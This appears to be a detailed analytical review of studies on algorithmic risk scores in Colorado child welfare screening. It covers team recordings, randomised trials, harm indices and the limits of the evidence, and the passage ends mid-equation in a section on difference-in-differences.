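Teams talked most about the scores that surprised them. They usually kept their decision and looked for a fault in the score. One worker admitted that a score had surprised them but said that "for the most part" scores didn't change what they thought. Eiermann and colleagues found no resistance to the tool on principle. The teams followed the procedure, opening the score when they were supposed to, and sometimes made a game of guessing it first.

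A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. The score was 16. A worker then brought up the child's lacerations again. They might have come from scratching, but somebody had said they couldn't rule out abuse, and the worker urged the others to take that doubt seriously. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. The score was 20, and a worker said they weren't comfortable with that decision. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation of both.

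The score gave neither team a new fact about the child, but it prompted both to reconsider something they already knew from the call. Both then moved towards doing more. This may be useful, but the study doesn't report what investigators found, so it is unknown whether these two decisions were better than the ones they replaced.

Staff had expected more than two changes. About three months before the launch, caseworkers and managers practised on old referrals with scores attached. They strongly agreed that the scores helped them think beyond the allegation, and several times they identified how their thinking would have differed without one. But in those sessions they also learned what had later happened to each family, whereas in a real meeting they had only the score and could not find out that morning whether it was right.

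### A flat line with wide margins

Eiermann and colleagues also used a logistic regression to test whether screening decisions were related to the score. Each additional point was associated with slightly lower odds of screening in, but the association was not statistically significant (coefficient -0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72).

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about -0.10 to 0.06. If teams screened in half of the referrals that scored 5, the screen-in rate for referrals that scored 15 could be anywhere from about 27 to 64 percent. The result rules out the possibility that teams mostly followed the score, but a modest association could easily have gone undetected.

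The estimate of 60 to 100 scored referrals also comes from the standard error. About that many would produce an error of 0.04 if scores were spread fairly evenly over the scale and teams screened in between half and two-thirds of referrals. With all 207, the error would have been closer to 0.025. By this estimate, the score changed the decision in 2 or 3 percent of the referrals where a team could see it.

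The regression alone can't show that scores rarely led workers to reconsider, though the researchers treat it as confirmation of this. Decisions can correlate with a score that nobody has seen, as they did in Allegheny before the AFST was introduced.

Before the launch, Douglas County's decisions were only loosely related to the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old referrals from January 2016 to April 2017 and found that staff had screened in 46 percent of children with a score of 1 and fewer than 60 percent of those with a score of 20, a gap of less than 14 percentage points. An association that weak would fall well within the confidence interval from the recordings, so the teams with scores may have been deciding much as the county had before the launch.

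### Which objections were true of the model

Readers can compare the teams' objections in the transcripts with the list of data that the model used. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the types of predictor but not their weights, so the comparison can show whether the model had a piece of information but not how much it affected the score.

| What a team said or assumed | Was it true of the DCDA? |
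|---|---|
| The score left out the child's injury | Yes, because the model had no data on the current allegation |
| The score missed a recent divorce or a parent stopping medication | Yes, unless the event had already produced a record in the model's data |
| The score took no account of where the child slept | Yes |
| The score missed a new step-parent | Only if the referral didn't list that person or the county couldn't match them to their records |
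| Old concerns inflated the score | Possibly, but the model counted old and recent referrals separately |
| Drinking described in the current report raised the score | No, although earlier allegations could have |
| A parent's criminal record raised the score | No |

The teams correctly recognized that the scores didn't reflect the current allegations, which was the model's biggest gap. The county's three-hour training had helped by telling everyone this. In two referrals, workers had relevant information that the model lacked. In one, a child had been physically injured during an altercation with their mother, and a caseworker said the team would assign the referral for investigation whatever the score. In the other, a divorce may have set off a parent's alcohol and drug problems, and a worker thought the score couldn't reflect something so recent.

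The workers' worst mistake was repeatedly expecting a parent's criminal history to produce a high score. The model had no data on criminal history apart from a few items about juvenile cases. The word "priors" may have encouraged this mistake, because teams used it for court records as well as for the child welfare records that the model did have. They looked up both kinds of record at the start of every discussion.

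A single remark could combine a true reason with a false one. The caseworker who wanted to investigate the injured child also said that the score "would be a 1" without the parent's criminal priors. The caseworker was right that the model had no data on the injury, but the criminal priors couldn't have raised the score. If the score was high, something else had raised it, perhaps earlier child welfare referrals that deserved another look.

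The mistake could do most harm when the score is low. Suppose a father has two convictions for assault, the family has no child welfare history, and the score is 3. The model had no data on the convictions, but a worker who thinks it weighed them may conclude that they don't matter much. The team then loses the benefit of knowing something the model doesn't include. In this example, a worker who distrusted the score for no good reason would do better than one who trusted it but misunderstood what went into it.

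Other objections were partly true. A team defended screening out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were "from the past" and child protection had already investigated them. The model did count old referrals, but it had separate counts for the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and for anything earlier, and for referrals that staff had screened in or out. The team was therefore disputing how much weight an old concern should carry, which a model trained on tens of thousands of families might be expected to estimate better.

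In the step-parent case, a team thought the score was too high because it reflected past allegations against a biological parent with whom the child didn't stay overnight, rather than the history of the step-parent with whom the child was temporarily living. The model had no data on sleeping arrangements, but it had inputs for other adults and could have counted the step-parent's history if the referral named that person. The team might have been correcting for a gap in either the model or the referral form.

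Nobody in the researchers' account suggested that the model might have missed some of a person's records, which workers could have checked. The county's system originally found a person's history only if the first name, last name, social security number and date of birth all matched exactly. The county later added rules to improve the matching, but a missing birth date could still leave the model with only part of the record. When one team saw a score of 1, which was lower than it expected, it supposed there was "probably no history". If the child welfare system on the next screen did show a history, a failed match would have been a better explanation and a very good reason to override the score.

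Some of the teams' reasons had nothing to do with predicting removals. The teams justified four screen-outs by saying that a family was already in contact with social workers, or that a parent had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules let workers deal with a new concern within an open assessment. The model had data on active child welfare cases, and its high score may have been a good forecast. But a second assessment would have achieved little, so both the score and the decision could have been right.

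### A true reason and a better decision

A true objection to the score isn't enough to show that an override was informed. The most important true objection, that the model had no data on the current allegation, applied to every referral. A team could raise it against any score it disliked, whether the call was alarming or mild and whether or not the team had understood it, so the objection can't be used to separate good overrides from bad ones.

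The teams also raised this objection only against scores they disagreed with. If a score of 19 deserves little weight because it leaves out what happened on Monday, a score of 2 deserves little weight for the same reason. Yet workers took a score that matched their decision as support for it. As a result, the scores could make the teams more confident when they agreed but rarely made them less confident when they disagreed. It is natural to look harder at evidence that conflicts with one's own view, and with a dozen minutes for each referral, the teams had to choose what to examine closely.

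Even a fact that points towards safety may not justify an override. In one referral about suspected neglect, a team screened a boy out despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that nobody had described him as malnourished, that he was given soap, if only in small pieces, and that he had eventually got home from school, details that the model did not have.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 referrals score 19 and 30 of them will end in a removal. Callers mention some reassuring detail in 40 of the 70 that won't end in a removal, and in 15 of the 30 that will. Of the 55 families with a reassuring detail, 15 will have a child removed, which is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for the whole group. A team that hears such a detail is right to think the family is safer than the average family with that score, but only slightly. The detail should therefore hardly change the team's decision,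 even though it is true and the model lacked it.

Some details might even have misled the teams. They tended to trust what doctors and police officers told them and to question statements from young children or from adults in the middle of a divorce. The model had no data on who was calling or how believable they were, so only the teams had this information. Whether it improved decisions depends on whether young children's statements really are a poor guide to danger. If they aren't, teams that discounted them would have done worse than teams that never heard them. And when a worker is reassured because a caller didn't mention something, the caller may not have known about it. Eiermann and colleagues name incomplete reports as one of the main reasons the decisions were hard.

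Since each team discussed the referral before opening the score, a researcher could use the recordings to check whether a detail the team used to discount the score had come up earlier. If the team had already discussed a step-parent, for example, the step-parent was probably part of its reasoning, but if the step-parent first came up after the team saw the score, the team may have been looking for an excuse. This comparison, which the study doesn't report, would not show whether the team had weighed the detail correctly.

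The transcript study has no data on what later happened to the children, so it cannot show whether staff were good at picking out the safe families among those with alarming records. The nearest evidence for Douglas County comes from the old referrals that Vaithianathan and colleagues scored before the launch. Staff had screened out over 40 percent of the children with a score of 20. Of those children, 27 percent were referred again and placed outside the home within two years. That is only somewhat below the 35 percent that the DCDA's display later gave for a score of 20. If staff had been good at identifying the safe families, one would expect a much lower figure. Part of the gap may exist because a child who has been screened out can be removed only after a new referral.

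The comparison is rough because the 35 percent comes from a wider area, the number of Douglas children who scored 20 was probably small, and some of the placements may have followed events that no one could have foreseen from the original call. Still, it gives little sign that the county relied on strong private information about future removals when it dismissed top-scoring families. The county may have relied on sound judgements of whether the call met the legal threshold, which removals two years later don't measure.

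### The county's randomised trial

The recordings were a by-product of a trial that compared teams with and without the score. That comparison comes closer to measuring the score's influence than the recordings do. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman reported the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (*Journal of Human Resources*, 2025). All three also co-wrote the transcript study, and none helped develop the tool.

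Each morning an administrator used an online randomiser to choose which RED teams would see scores that day. The other teams worked as usual.

Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest that workers worried more about wrongly dismissing a family than about investigating one unnecessarily. The recordings fit this explanation, since both of the changed decisions led to more intervention. One team also worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out a family "because of the score". The county had planned for managers to review such dismissals, which gave teams a reason to follow a high score even if they didn't believe it. Screening in a family with a low score carried no comparable risk, although the county planned to look back at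 some of those cases occasionally.

In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found a different pattern at the lower end, where fewer investigations ended without a removal after the score was introduced. Allegheny's screeners saw the score before making their recommendation, while Douglas County's teams saw it after they had mostly decided. This difference in timing might explain the contrast, but so might many other differences between the counties.

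Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that an earlier version of the trial paper estimated that the tool cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, or a little over half a minute of a 12-minute discussion. The saving is slightly puzzling because opening the score was an extra step at the end. Teams may have ended the discussion sooner when the score agreed with them, or they may have read the file less carefully because they knew a summary was coming. The same version found that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources. A well-informed team should do this, but outcome data would be needed to show that relying less on the score was right in those cases.

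*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial as too small to detect effects on what happened to families later, partly because of the pandemic and partly because of how it assigned the scores. Such effects would have been hard to detect in any case. By a rough calculation, two or three teams a morning, with about five referrals each, would handle perhaps 2,500 to 3,800 referrals in a year. If each group had 1,500, the trial would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 5 percentage points in the screen-in rate. But if 3 percent of the families without a score went on to have a child removed, the score would have had to cut that rate by about half for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

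Dividing the referrals by risk level leaves even fewer in each comparison. If a quarter of them counted as high-risk, the trial could reliably have detected only a change of about 10 percentage points or more in how often teams screened in those high-risk referrals. The slight increase is therefore weak evidence, and Eiermann and colleagues call it suggestive.

The trial assigned scores to teams, but the same 40 or so workers moved between teams, so someone who saw scores on Monday could be in a team without them on Tuesday. The recordings show that workers liked to guess scores, even for referrals that had arrived after 5 pm and had none. If they applied what they had learned from the scores in meetings without them, the two groups would have behaved more alike, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect.

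Families also moved between the groups, because each new referral of a family went to whichever team was available, with or without a score. If half the teams had scores, a family referred three times would have had a seven in eight chance of at least one discussion with a score. This hardly affects a comparison of screening decisions, because each decision belongs to one group. It greatly affects a comparison of removals or injuries a year later, because by then many families first discussed without a score would have been discussed again with one. In a later trial elsewhere in Colorado, Grimon and Mills assigned each household to a group once and kept it there whenever it was reported again.

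## A randomized trial in a large Colorado county

The trial that kept each household in one group ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Three or four teams of five or six people met each weekday morning, with about 170 workers taking turns on the teams. The teams screened in about 30 percent of referrals, well below the national average.

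The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which had built the Douglas County tool, also built this one. It trained the model on about 500,000 records of referred children from across the state, from 2010 to 2014, to predict removal within two years. The model ranks children about as well as version 2 of the AFST. Given one child who was removed and one who wasn't, it ranks the removed child higher 76 percent of the time. It has no data on the current allegation, because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers that calculate the scores.

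Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection, and 71 percent of the children had some family history with the agency. Workers could already look up nearly all of the records the score summarizes.

At each meeting, one worker looked up records while another took notes, and somebody read the caller's report aloud. Then someone, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed a score for every child on the referral, with the highest score most prominent, or no scores if the family was in the control group. The team talked until everyone agreed. Workers didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down for 73 percent of the children who had one.

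### One assignment per household

When a family was first reported, a computer randomly assigned its mother to the score group or the control group, and her children kept that assignment whenever anyone reported them again. Grimon and Mills randomized mothers because many of these families don't stay in one household, and a child might appear on one referral with a father and on the next with a stepfather.

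The Centre for Social Data Analytics ran the randomization and made some mistakes. It overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped. A repair in March 2021 then moved 80 children from the control group to the score group. The Centre also assigned children with no recorded mother one at a time, and gave the whole sibling group a score if any sibling was assigned one. Three such siblings would stay in the control group one time in eight, instead of one time in two. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting for the number of siblings. After these corrections, the two groups looked alike on the characteristics the researchers checked, including age, risk score and earlier referrals.

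### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital and emergency room records. They counted visits starting 30 days after the referral to exclude most of those prompted by an investigation. Their harm index, on which a lower number is better, combines several kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with abuse or neglect. They expressed the count for each kind in standard deviations from the control group's average, took the mean across kinds, and standardized the result.

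The results differ somewhat between the paper's first version, from January 2025, and Grimon and Mills' February 2026 revision. The first version's main results cover only the 3,431 children whose first referral came in the trial's first year, while the revision uses all 4,681. The table shows the estimated effect of access to the score, with its standard error in brackets. As a rule of thumb, the true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

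| Outcome per child | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions | -0.060 (0.024), from 0.210 | -0.034 (0.019), from 0.166 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma visits | -0.10 (0.056), from 0.660 | -0.069 (0.043), from 0.543 |
| Avoidable emergency room visits | -0.020 (0.022), from 0.168 | -0.016 (0.017), from 0.137 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | -0.0072 (0.0047), from 0.020 | -0.0052 (0.0036), from 0.015 |
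| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | -0.0014 (0.0043), from 0.013 | -0.0019 (0.0034), from 0.012 |
| Visits involving substance abuse or exposure | Not in the index | -0.034 (0.018), from 0.079 |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | -0.061 (0.030) | -0.050 (0.025) |

In the first version, injury admissions fell 29 percent, from 21 to 15 per 100 children. In the revision, they fell 21 percent, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.068). The result for the harm index is significant at that level in both versions.

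By August 2020, the researchers had filed a plan for the trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists register experiments. But the plan didn't include restricting the hospital results to children who entered in the trial's first year, or a method for combining the outcomes into an index. The restriction makes sense because children who entered in the last months had little time to turn up in hospital records before the data ended in June 2022, and after March 2022 the county showed scores for every family. Still, the 29 percent figure comes from a sample that the researchers chose afterwards, so the 21 percent figure is safer to quote.

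That subsample also had a slight imbalance. Children who had been to hospital before the trial were about 5 percentage points less likely to be in the score group, which could make the score look protective even if it wasn't. Adjusting for earlier hospital visits and other characteristics moved the harm index estimate only from -0.061 to -0.056, so the imbalance explains little of the estimated effect.

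Adding substance-related visits to the index also made some difference. With the original five outcomes, the estimate for all 4,681 children was -0.049 (standard error 0.026), just short of the threshold for statistical significance, and with six outcomes it is just past that threshold. The evidence is about equally strong either way, and an effect close to zero remains possible.

A small number of children also have a large influence on the average. In the revision, 1.5 percent of the control group were in the top 1 percent of the harm index, and access to the score cut this by 0.88 percentage points (standard error 0.31). This means roughly 31 children in the control group and 16 in the larger score group. These children's index values ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged 6, having fewer of them would alone account for the whole fall in the index. Preventing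 the worst cases is the agency's main aim, but a result that depends on a few dozen children could be rather different in a second trial. To check whether the skew was producing a false result, Grimon and Mills reshuffled the group assignments at random, and only about 4 percent of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one.

The county didn't get these results by investigating more families. Among children not recorded as Black, who made up 96 percent of the sample, access to the score changed the screen-in rate by 0.8 percentage points (standard error 2.1). Teams also didn't spend noticeably longer on each referral. Parents didn't seem to be avoiding hospitals, since lower-priority visits didn't fall. The revision includes a further check based on the roughly 11 percent of children in the score group whose teams tried to open the score but couldn't because the tool was temporarily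 unavailable. These children did about as well as the control group.

The agency's own records show much less evidence of an effect. Later referrals fell by 0.10 from 2.16 (standard error 0.14), and the share of children removed rose by 0.3 percentage points from 3.5 (standard error 0.7). The trial was too small to estimate the effect on removals precisely. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the weak result for referrals is more surprising. They point out that referrals from the police, which investigators often substantiate, fell by 12.5 percent while those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, though either change could be due to chance.

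### How a score could help a team that doesn't follow it

Grimon and Mills use a simple model to explain how a score could improve decisions without dictating them. Each child has a true risk *r*, which the team can't see. From the call and the records, the team forms an impression *m*, which is *r* plus some random error. Because the impression may be wrong, a sensible team pulls its estimate towards *a*, the average risk among all referred children:

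E[*r*|*m*] = (1 − *g*)*a* + *gm*

Here E[*r*|*m*] is the team's best estimate of the risk given its impression, and *g* is the impression's reliability. It equals the variance of true risk divided by the variance of true risk plus the variance of the error, so it runs from 0 for a worthless impression to 1 for a perfect one. (The paper uses the Greek letters alpha and gamma for *a* and *g*.)

Suppose the average risk is 10, on a scale unrelated to the 1 to 20 score, and the team's impression of Daniel is 18. If the impression's reliability, *g*, is 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14. If seeing the score helps the team make sense of his family's records and reliability rises to 0.8, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 18 = 16.4. For another child, with an impression of 4, the same increase in reliability lowers the estimate from 7 to 5.2.

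Giving impressions more weight doesn't by itself help a team that can investigate only a fixed number of families, because it spreads out the estimates without changing the order of the children. The improvement comes from more accurate impressions. If the variance of true risk is 16 and the impressions have a reliability of 0.5, their error variance is also 16 and the team's estimates have an average squared error of 8. At a reliability of 0.8, the error variance falls to 4 and the average squared error to 3.2.

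In the model, only underestimates harm children, and large ones do disproportionate damage. If *p* is the true risk minus the estimate, harm is *p*² when *p* is positive and zero otherwise. Average harm in the example would fall from 4 to 1.6, even though the team's average estimate of risk stays at 10. Harm can therefore fall in the model while the number of investigations stays the same, which fits what happened in the county.

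The model assumes that the score makes impressions more reliable, so it can't be evidence for that claim. A Douglas County worker who saw the score and believed that criminal records had raised it might have ended up with a less accurate impression. The model also doesn't distinguish between a team that reads the records better and one that pays more attention to the caller, because *m* combines the call and the file in a single impression.

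A team may also overestimate the average risk for some group. If the team believes the average is 14 when it is really 10, its estimate for a child with an impression of 4 is 2 points too high at a reliability of 0.5, but only 0.8 points too high at 0.8. Grimon and Mills suggest that something like this happened with low-scoring Black children. In the control group, these children were 43 percentage points more likely to be screened in than other low-scoring children (standard error 13). Access to the score cut that gap by 40 points (standard error 18). But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. The preregistered analysis, which used the full 1 to 20 score instead of splitting it at the median, gave a less certain result.

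The first version also claimed very strong evidence that the score narrowed gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, taken together. Grimon and Mills withdrew that claim in the revision after finding an error in how they ran the statistical test. The estimated gaps still shrink by half or more, but none of the changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Different children at the same scores

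Teams in the control group were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score, which they couldn't see, as one with a low score. Showing them the score hardly changed that. (An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result came from including 544 children who went to overflow meetings where nobody opened the tool.)

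The legal test depends on the allegation, not the score, so a flat line doesn't necessarily mean that the teams chose badly. The agency had also investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so visiting them again might have achieved little.

If teams investigated as many children as before, at much the same scores, any benefit from better screening must have come mostly from different choices among children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills test this mainly by comparing the children whom teams screened out in the two groups. These children had the same average risk in both groups, and nobody investigated them after that first referral. If those in the score group did better later, the most likely reason is that their teams had screened out safer children. Their harm index was 0.060 standard deviations lower in the revision (standard error 0.033). Measuring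 harm with hospital records avoids much of the selective labels problem.

Investigators also found injuries on 11 percent of the children whom teams had screened in with a score, compared with 6 percent of those screened in without one. Only about a fifth of these injuries were visible or serious, such as bruises, burns and fractures. The investigators weren't supposed to see the score, but they could have found it in the meeting notes. Among children scoring 16 or above, teams with a score were also more inclined than teams without one to screen in those with worse hospital records from the previous six months, which the teams couldn't see.

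The most telling result on overrides concerns children whose referrals scored 20, the highest possible score. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, the children they screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. Teams that could see the score screened out about the same share, but harm among those children was 0.44 lower (p = 0.071), according to Grimon and Mills' first version. These teams seem to have been fairly good at choosing which families to screen out despite the score. Investigating every referral that scored 20 would have increased the county's investigations by a fifth and, on these figures, prevented much less harm than if teams had not seen the score.

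This result is the closest the Colorado research comes to evidence that overrides of a working score added information, but it doesn't show that the information came from the call. After seeing a score of 20, a team might have gone back to the records and found that the worst events were ten years old.

The estimates also imply that investigations were very effective. Screened-out children made up 70 percent of the sample. If their average risk was 0.060 standard deviations lower with the score, the average risk of the investigated 30 percent must have been about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Yet by the same arithmetic, later harm among the investigated children fell slightly, so their investigations would have had to prevent all of the extra harm. That seems optimistic, since only 3 percent of investigations lead to a foster care placement within 90 days, though an investigation can help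 a family in other ways. The margins of error are wide enough that the true improvement could easily be smaller.

### What the teams wrote down

The county gave the researchers the notes that teams typed during their meetings, with names removed. In one note, a team recorded scores of 8, 2 and 1, the family's past use of a crisis centre, and the decision to offer voluntary help instead of an investigation. Other notes are jumbled sentence fragments.

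In the first version, Grimon and Mills looked for changes in common phrases and used a standard method for sorting documents by topic. Neither approach revealed a pattern. They then made lists of words based on what they thought a score might change. They hadn't registered this analysis because they didn't know at the time that they would get the notes.

One list was about family structure, with words such as "sibling", "kids" and "custody". These appeared in the notes for 59 percent of children in the control group, and 4.1 percentage points more often when the team had a score (standard error 2.2). The other list was about time, with words for urgency ("immediate"), the past ("prior", "history") and the present ("new", "now", "sober"). These appeared for 65 percent of control children, and 4.3 points more often with a score (standard error 2.1). The increase was among children in the top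 three fifths of scores, who had more history to discuss.

Grimon and Mills conclude that the score drew teams' attention to information that complemented it. Teams could put less effort into piecing together the family's past and concentrate on what the caller was reporting now and whether it was a change. In Daniel's case, a team that sees a high score might spend less time counting his mother's earlier referrals and more time considering that her boyfriend has just moved in.

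This is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. The second list mixes words about the past with words about the present, so its count would also rise if teams talked more about old referrals and no more about the current allegation. The tool also displays a separate score for each child, which might lead a note-taker to write "kids" even if the team hadn't thought harder about any of them. Counting words about the past and the present separately would be a better test. The researchers also had no text from the hotline calls, so they couldn't check how much of the callers' information teams discussed, or whether they discussed the right parts.

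The revision adds a more neutral analysis. Grimon and Mills used a language model to sort notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics alone whether a team had seen a score. Given one referral with a score and one without, the prediction method picked the one with the score about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. So the notes changed only slightly, and this analysis doesn't show how. Some of the difference could come from mentions of the tool itself, if the notes still included entries such as "No Score".

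The notes are more useful for showing which children benefited. About half contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". In the revision, access to the score lowered the harm index by about 0.10 for children whose notes did, and had no measurable effect on the rest. The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit. Children in these groups had more harm to prevent, so one would expect a larger reduction. But a summary of the records could also plausibly help most when a team is unsure what to do.

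Even so, the benefit may have come from the score reminding teams to think about the family's history, rather than from the number itself. Control teams also opened the tool and found no score, so both groups had some kind of reminder. Grimon and Mills still say they can't rule out this explanation.

### Comparing the teams with the score alone

The trial had no group in which the county used the score alone to decide which children to investigate, because state law wouldn't have allowed it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in the control group if the county had ranked the children by score and investigated the top 30 percent.

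Each child in the control group falls into one of four categories:

| | The score would screen in | The score would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| **Team screened in** | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
| **Team screened out** | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation | Use the actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours the score, since it means the rule never hurts a child by calling off an investigation. For the bottom left, the researchers tried benefits from zero to 4 standard deviations of the harm index. They didn't let any child's harm fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits, so a child who was never hurt gains nothing from an investigation. They think the real benefit is less than 1 standard deviation, because even children who went into foster care were less than half a standard deviation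 worse off than the others.

With benefits in that range, the teams with a score had less harm than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. With larger assumed benefits, the two did about equally well.

A rough calculation shows that this settles little. The screen-in rate hardly varied with the score, so the control teams had already investigated about 30 percent of the children whom the rule would pick. The rule would add the other 70 percent, or about 21 percent of all children. To match the teams' 0.061 reduction, it would have to reduce harm to these added children by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. But the 90 percent confidence interval for the teams' reduction runs from about 0.01 to 0.11, so the required average could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.52 standard deviations, and nobody knows where in that range the true benefit of an investigation lies.

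The comparison may also understate the benefit of using the score. It subtracts the same amount from every child whose harm is high enough. If an investigation reduces harm by 0.5 standard deviations, a child at 10 goes to 9.5. But an investigation that got a violent adult out of the home might take the same child from 10 to nearly zero. Much of the harm falls on a few children, and high scorers have more of it, so a rule that reached even a handful of those children could prevent more harm than this method estimates.

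According to the abstract of the first version, these comparisons "confirm" complementarity, which is too strong. The trial provides reasonable evidence that teams did better with a score than without one. It provides much weaker evidence that they did better than the score alone would have, though they are unlikely to have done much worse. The comparison favours the teams more clearly where it needs few assumptions. Following the rule would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than control teams did, and the researchers found no sign that these children would have been safer as a result.

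Comparing the teams with the rule is also a limited test, because the rule's model was trained to predict removals. A model trained to predict hospital visits from richer data might do better, although Grimon and Mills tried a simple version and found that it probably wouldn't have outperformed the teams.

### One county and one research programme

The trial was part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also developed the Allegheny tool. The Centre for Social Data Analytics built the model, supplied the scores and carried out the randomization. Grimon and Mills work at universities in Stockholm and Indiana, and their main funding came from a centre at Princeton. The hospital data are the best protection against bias, because neither the developers nor the agency could affect what hospitals recorded. The researchers have also published corrections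 that weakened their results. However, no team without ties to the developers has repeated the trial.

Screeners in other counties may use a score differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomized evaluation in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child referrals. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later referrals for maltreatment. Supervisors there seem to have acted on the score itself. In the Colorado county, the teams ignored the score's ranking and apparently benefited anyway, so whether a score helps people use other information better may depend on how a county works.

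Some features of the Colorado county may also have helped. It is 92 percent white and somewhat richer than average, and its workers helped design the tool and made decisions in groups. A screener working alone with a queue of calls might have less time to reconsider a family after seeing an unexpected score.

### Why Douglas County's trial found less

In the Douglas County trial, screening decisions changed only slightly, and the researchers couldn't establish whether children were any safer. The most important difference between the two trials may be what each could measure. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at screening decisions, they would have found the same number of investigations, at the same scores, with or without the tool, and might have concluded that it made no difference. Their encouraging results all depend on data about what later happened to the children. The flat relationship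 between scores and decisions in the Douglas County recordings therefore doesn't prove that the score was useless there.

Keeping households in one group also made long-term outcomes easier to study. In the larger county, 42 percent of children were referred again during the trial. Under Douglas County's design, at least half of the re-referred control children, or about a fifth of all control children, would have had a discussion with a score at some point. The pandemic also disrupted follow-up in Douglas County, whereas the later trial began once reports had recovered to at least 80 percent of their usual level. The larger county's size may matter less, since Douglas County probably handled a similar number of referrals during its trial year.

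These points explain why one trial could detect an effect that the other might have missed. The score may also have had a larger effect in the bigger county because teams there saw it earlier. Douglas County's teams had usually reached a view before they opened the score. In the later trial, teams opened it after hearing the call but before deliberating, so it could influence their questions without anyone having to retract a position.

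This difference matters because the reported effect is so large. In the Douglas County recordings, the score visibly changed perhaps 2 or 3 percent of decisions. In the larger county, a fall of 0.034 injury admissions per child comes to about 88 fewer admissions among the 2,583 children in the score group. If the score had changed the decision for only 3 percent of them, or 77 children, each change would have had to prevent more than one admission on average, but the average child in the control group had only 0.17. Either the score affected far more decisions than it did in Douglas County, or the true effect on injuries is much smaller than the estimate, or both.

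Teams in the larger county may also have understood the tool better than Douglas County's teams did. At the end of the trial, their supervisors correctly recalled that the score only summarized a family's history, while Douglas County's workers kept wrongly assuming that it used criminal records. But the first finding comes from conversations with supervisors and the second from recordings of ordinary meetings, where mistakes are easier to catch. Managers in the larger county encouraged teams to look at the score but didn't monitor whether they used it, whereas Douglas County planned to review dismissals of high-scoring families.

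The two models also differed. Douglas County's drew heavily on public benefit records, and its highest score meant a 35 percent chance of removal, compared with 48 percent in the larger county. A team has more reason to reconsider its judgment when the score distinguishes more sharply between high-risk and low-risk families. Two trials are too few to show which of their many differences mattered. Timing would be the easiest to test, since a county could randomly vary whether its teams open the score before or after they deliberate.

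## A county where only morning teams saw the score

In December 2021 a large county in the western United States gave its screening teams a risk score, but its case management system could display the score only in morning sessions. Afternoon teams worked without it. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this technical limit to estimate how the score affected screening, much as a trial would.

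Neither they nor Grimon and Mills name the county they studied, but the two counties are almost certainly different. Grimon and Mills' trial began 13 months before this county had a tool. The agency in their trial screened in about 30 percent of referrals, compared with 42 percent here, and recorded 3.6 percent of the children as Black, compared with 17 percent here. Douglas County doesn't fit either, because its tool dates from 2019. This county may still be in Colorado, since it also calls its teams RED teams.

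Rhema Vaithianathan directs the Centre for Social Data Analytics, according to its *CSDA news*. This tool appears to be the Centre's work too, as it has the same target and number of possible inputs (460) as Douglas County's. She therefore has a stake in how it performs, although small effects that fade do not make the tool look very good.

### Four referrals an hour

A supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour to discuss up to four referrals. They review the caller's account, the family's earlier referrals, and any criminal or family court history. They can screen the referral out, send it for a formal investigation, or send it to Family Assessment Response, a less intrusive track in which the caseworker still meets the family but makes no formal finding. The choice matters to parents because a formal finding of abuse or neglect usually puts the person responsible on a state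 registry and can bar them from certain jobs.

Teams that can see the score also see a colour, from green to red, and a label, from "very low" to "very high". As in the other Colorado models, the score does not take the current allegation into account.

### Comparing mornings with afternoons

Haim and Vaithianathan set out a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the launch morning teams screened in 50 percent of low-scoring referrals and afternoon teams 40 percent. Afterwards the rates are 44 and 39 percent. The morning rate fell by 6 points, but the afternoon rate fell by 1 point without any score, so the estimated effect of the score is a fall of 5 points. As an equation, this is:

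*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*Morning* + *b*₂*Post* + *b*₃(*Morning* × *Post*)

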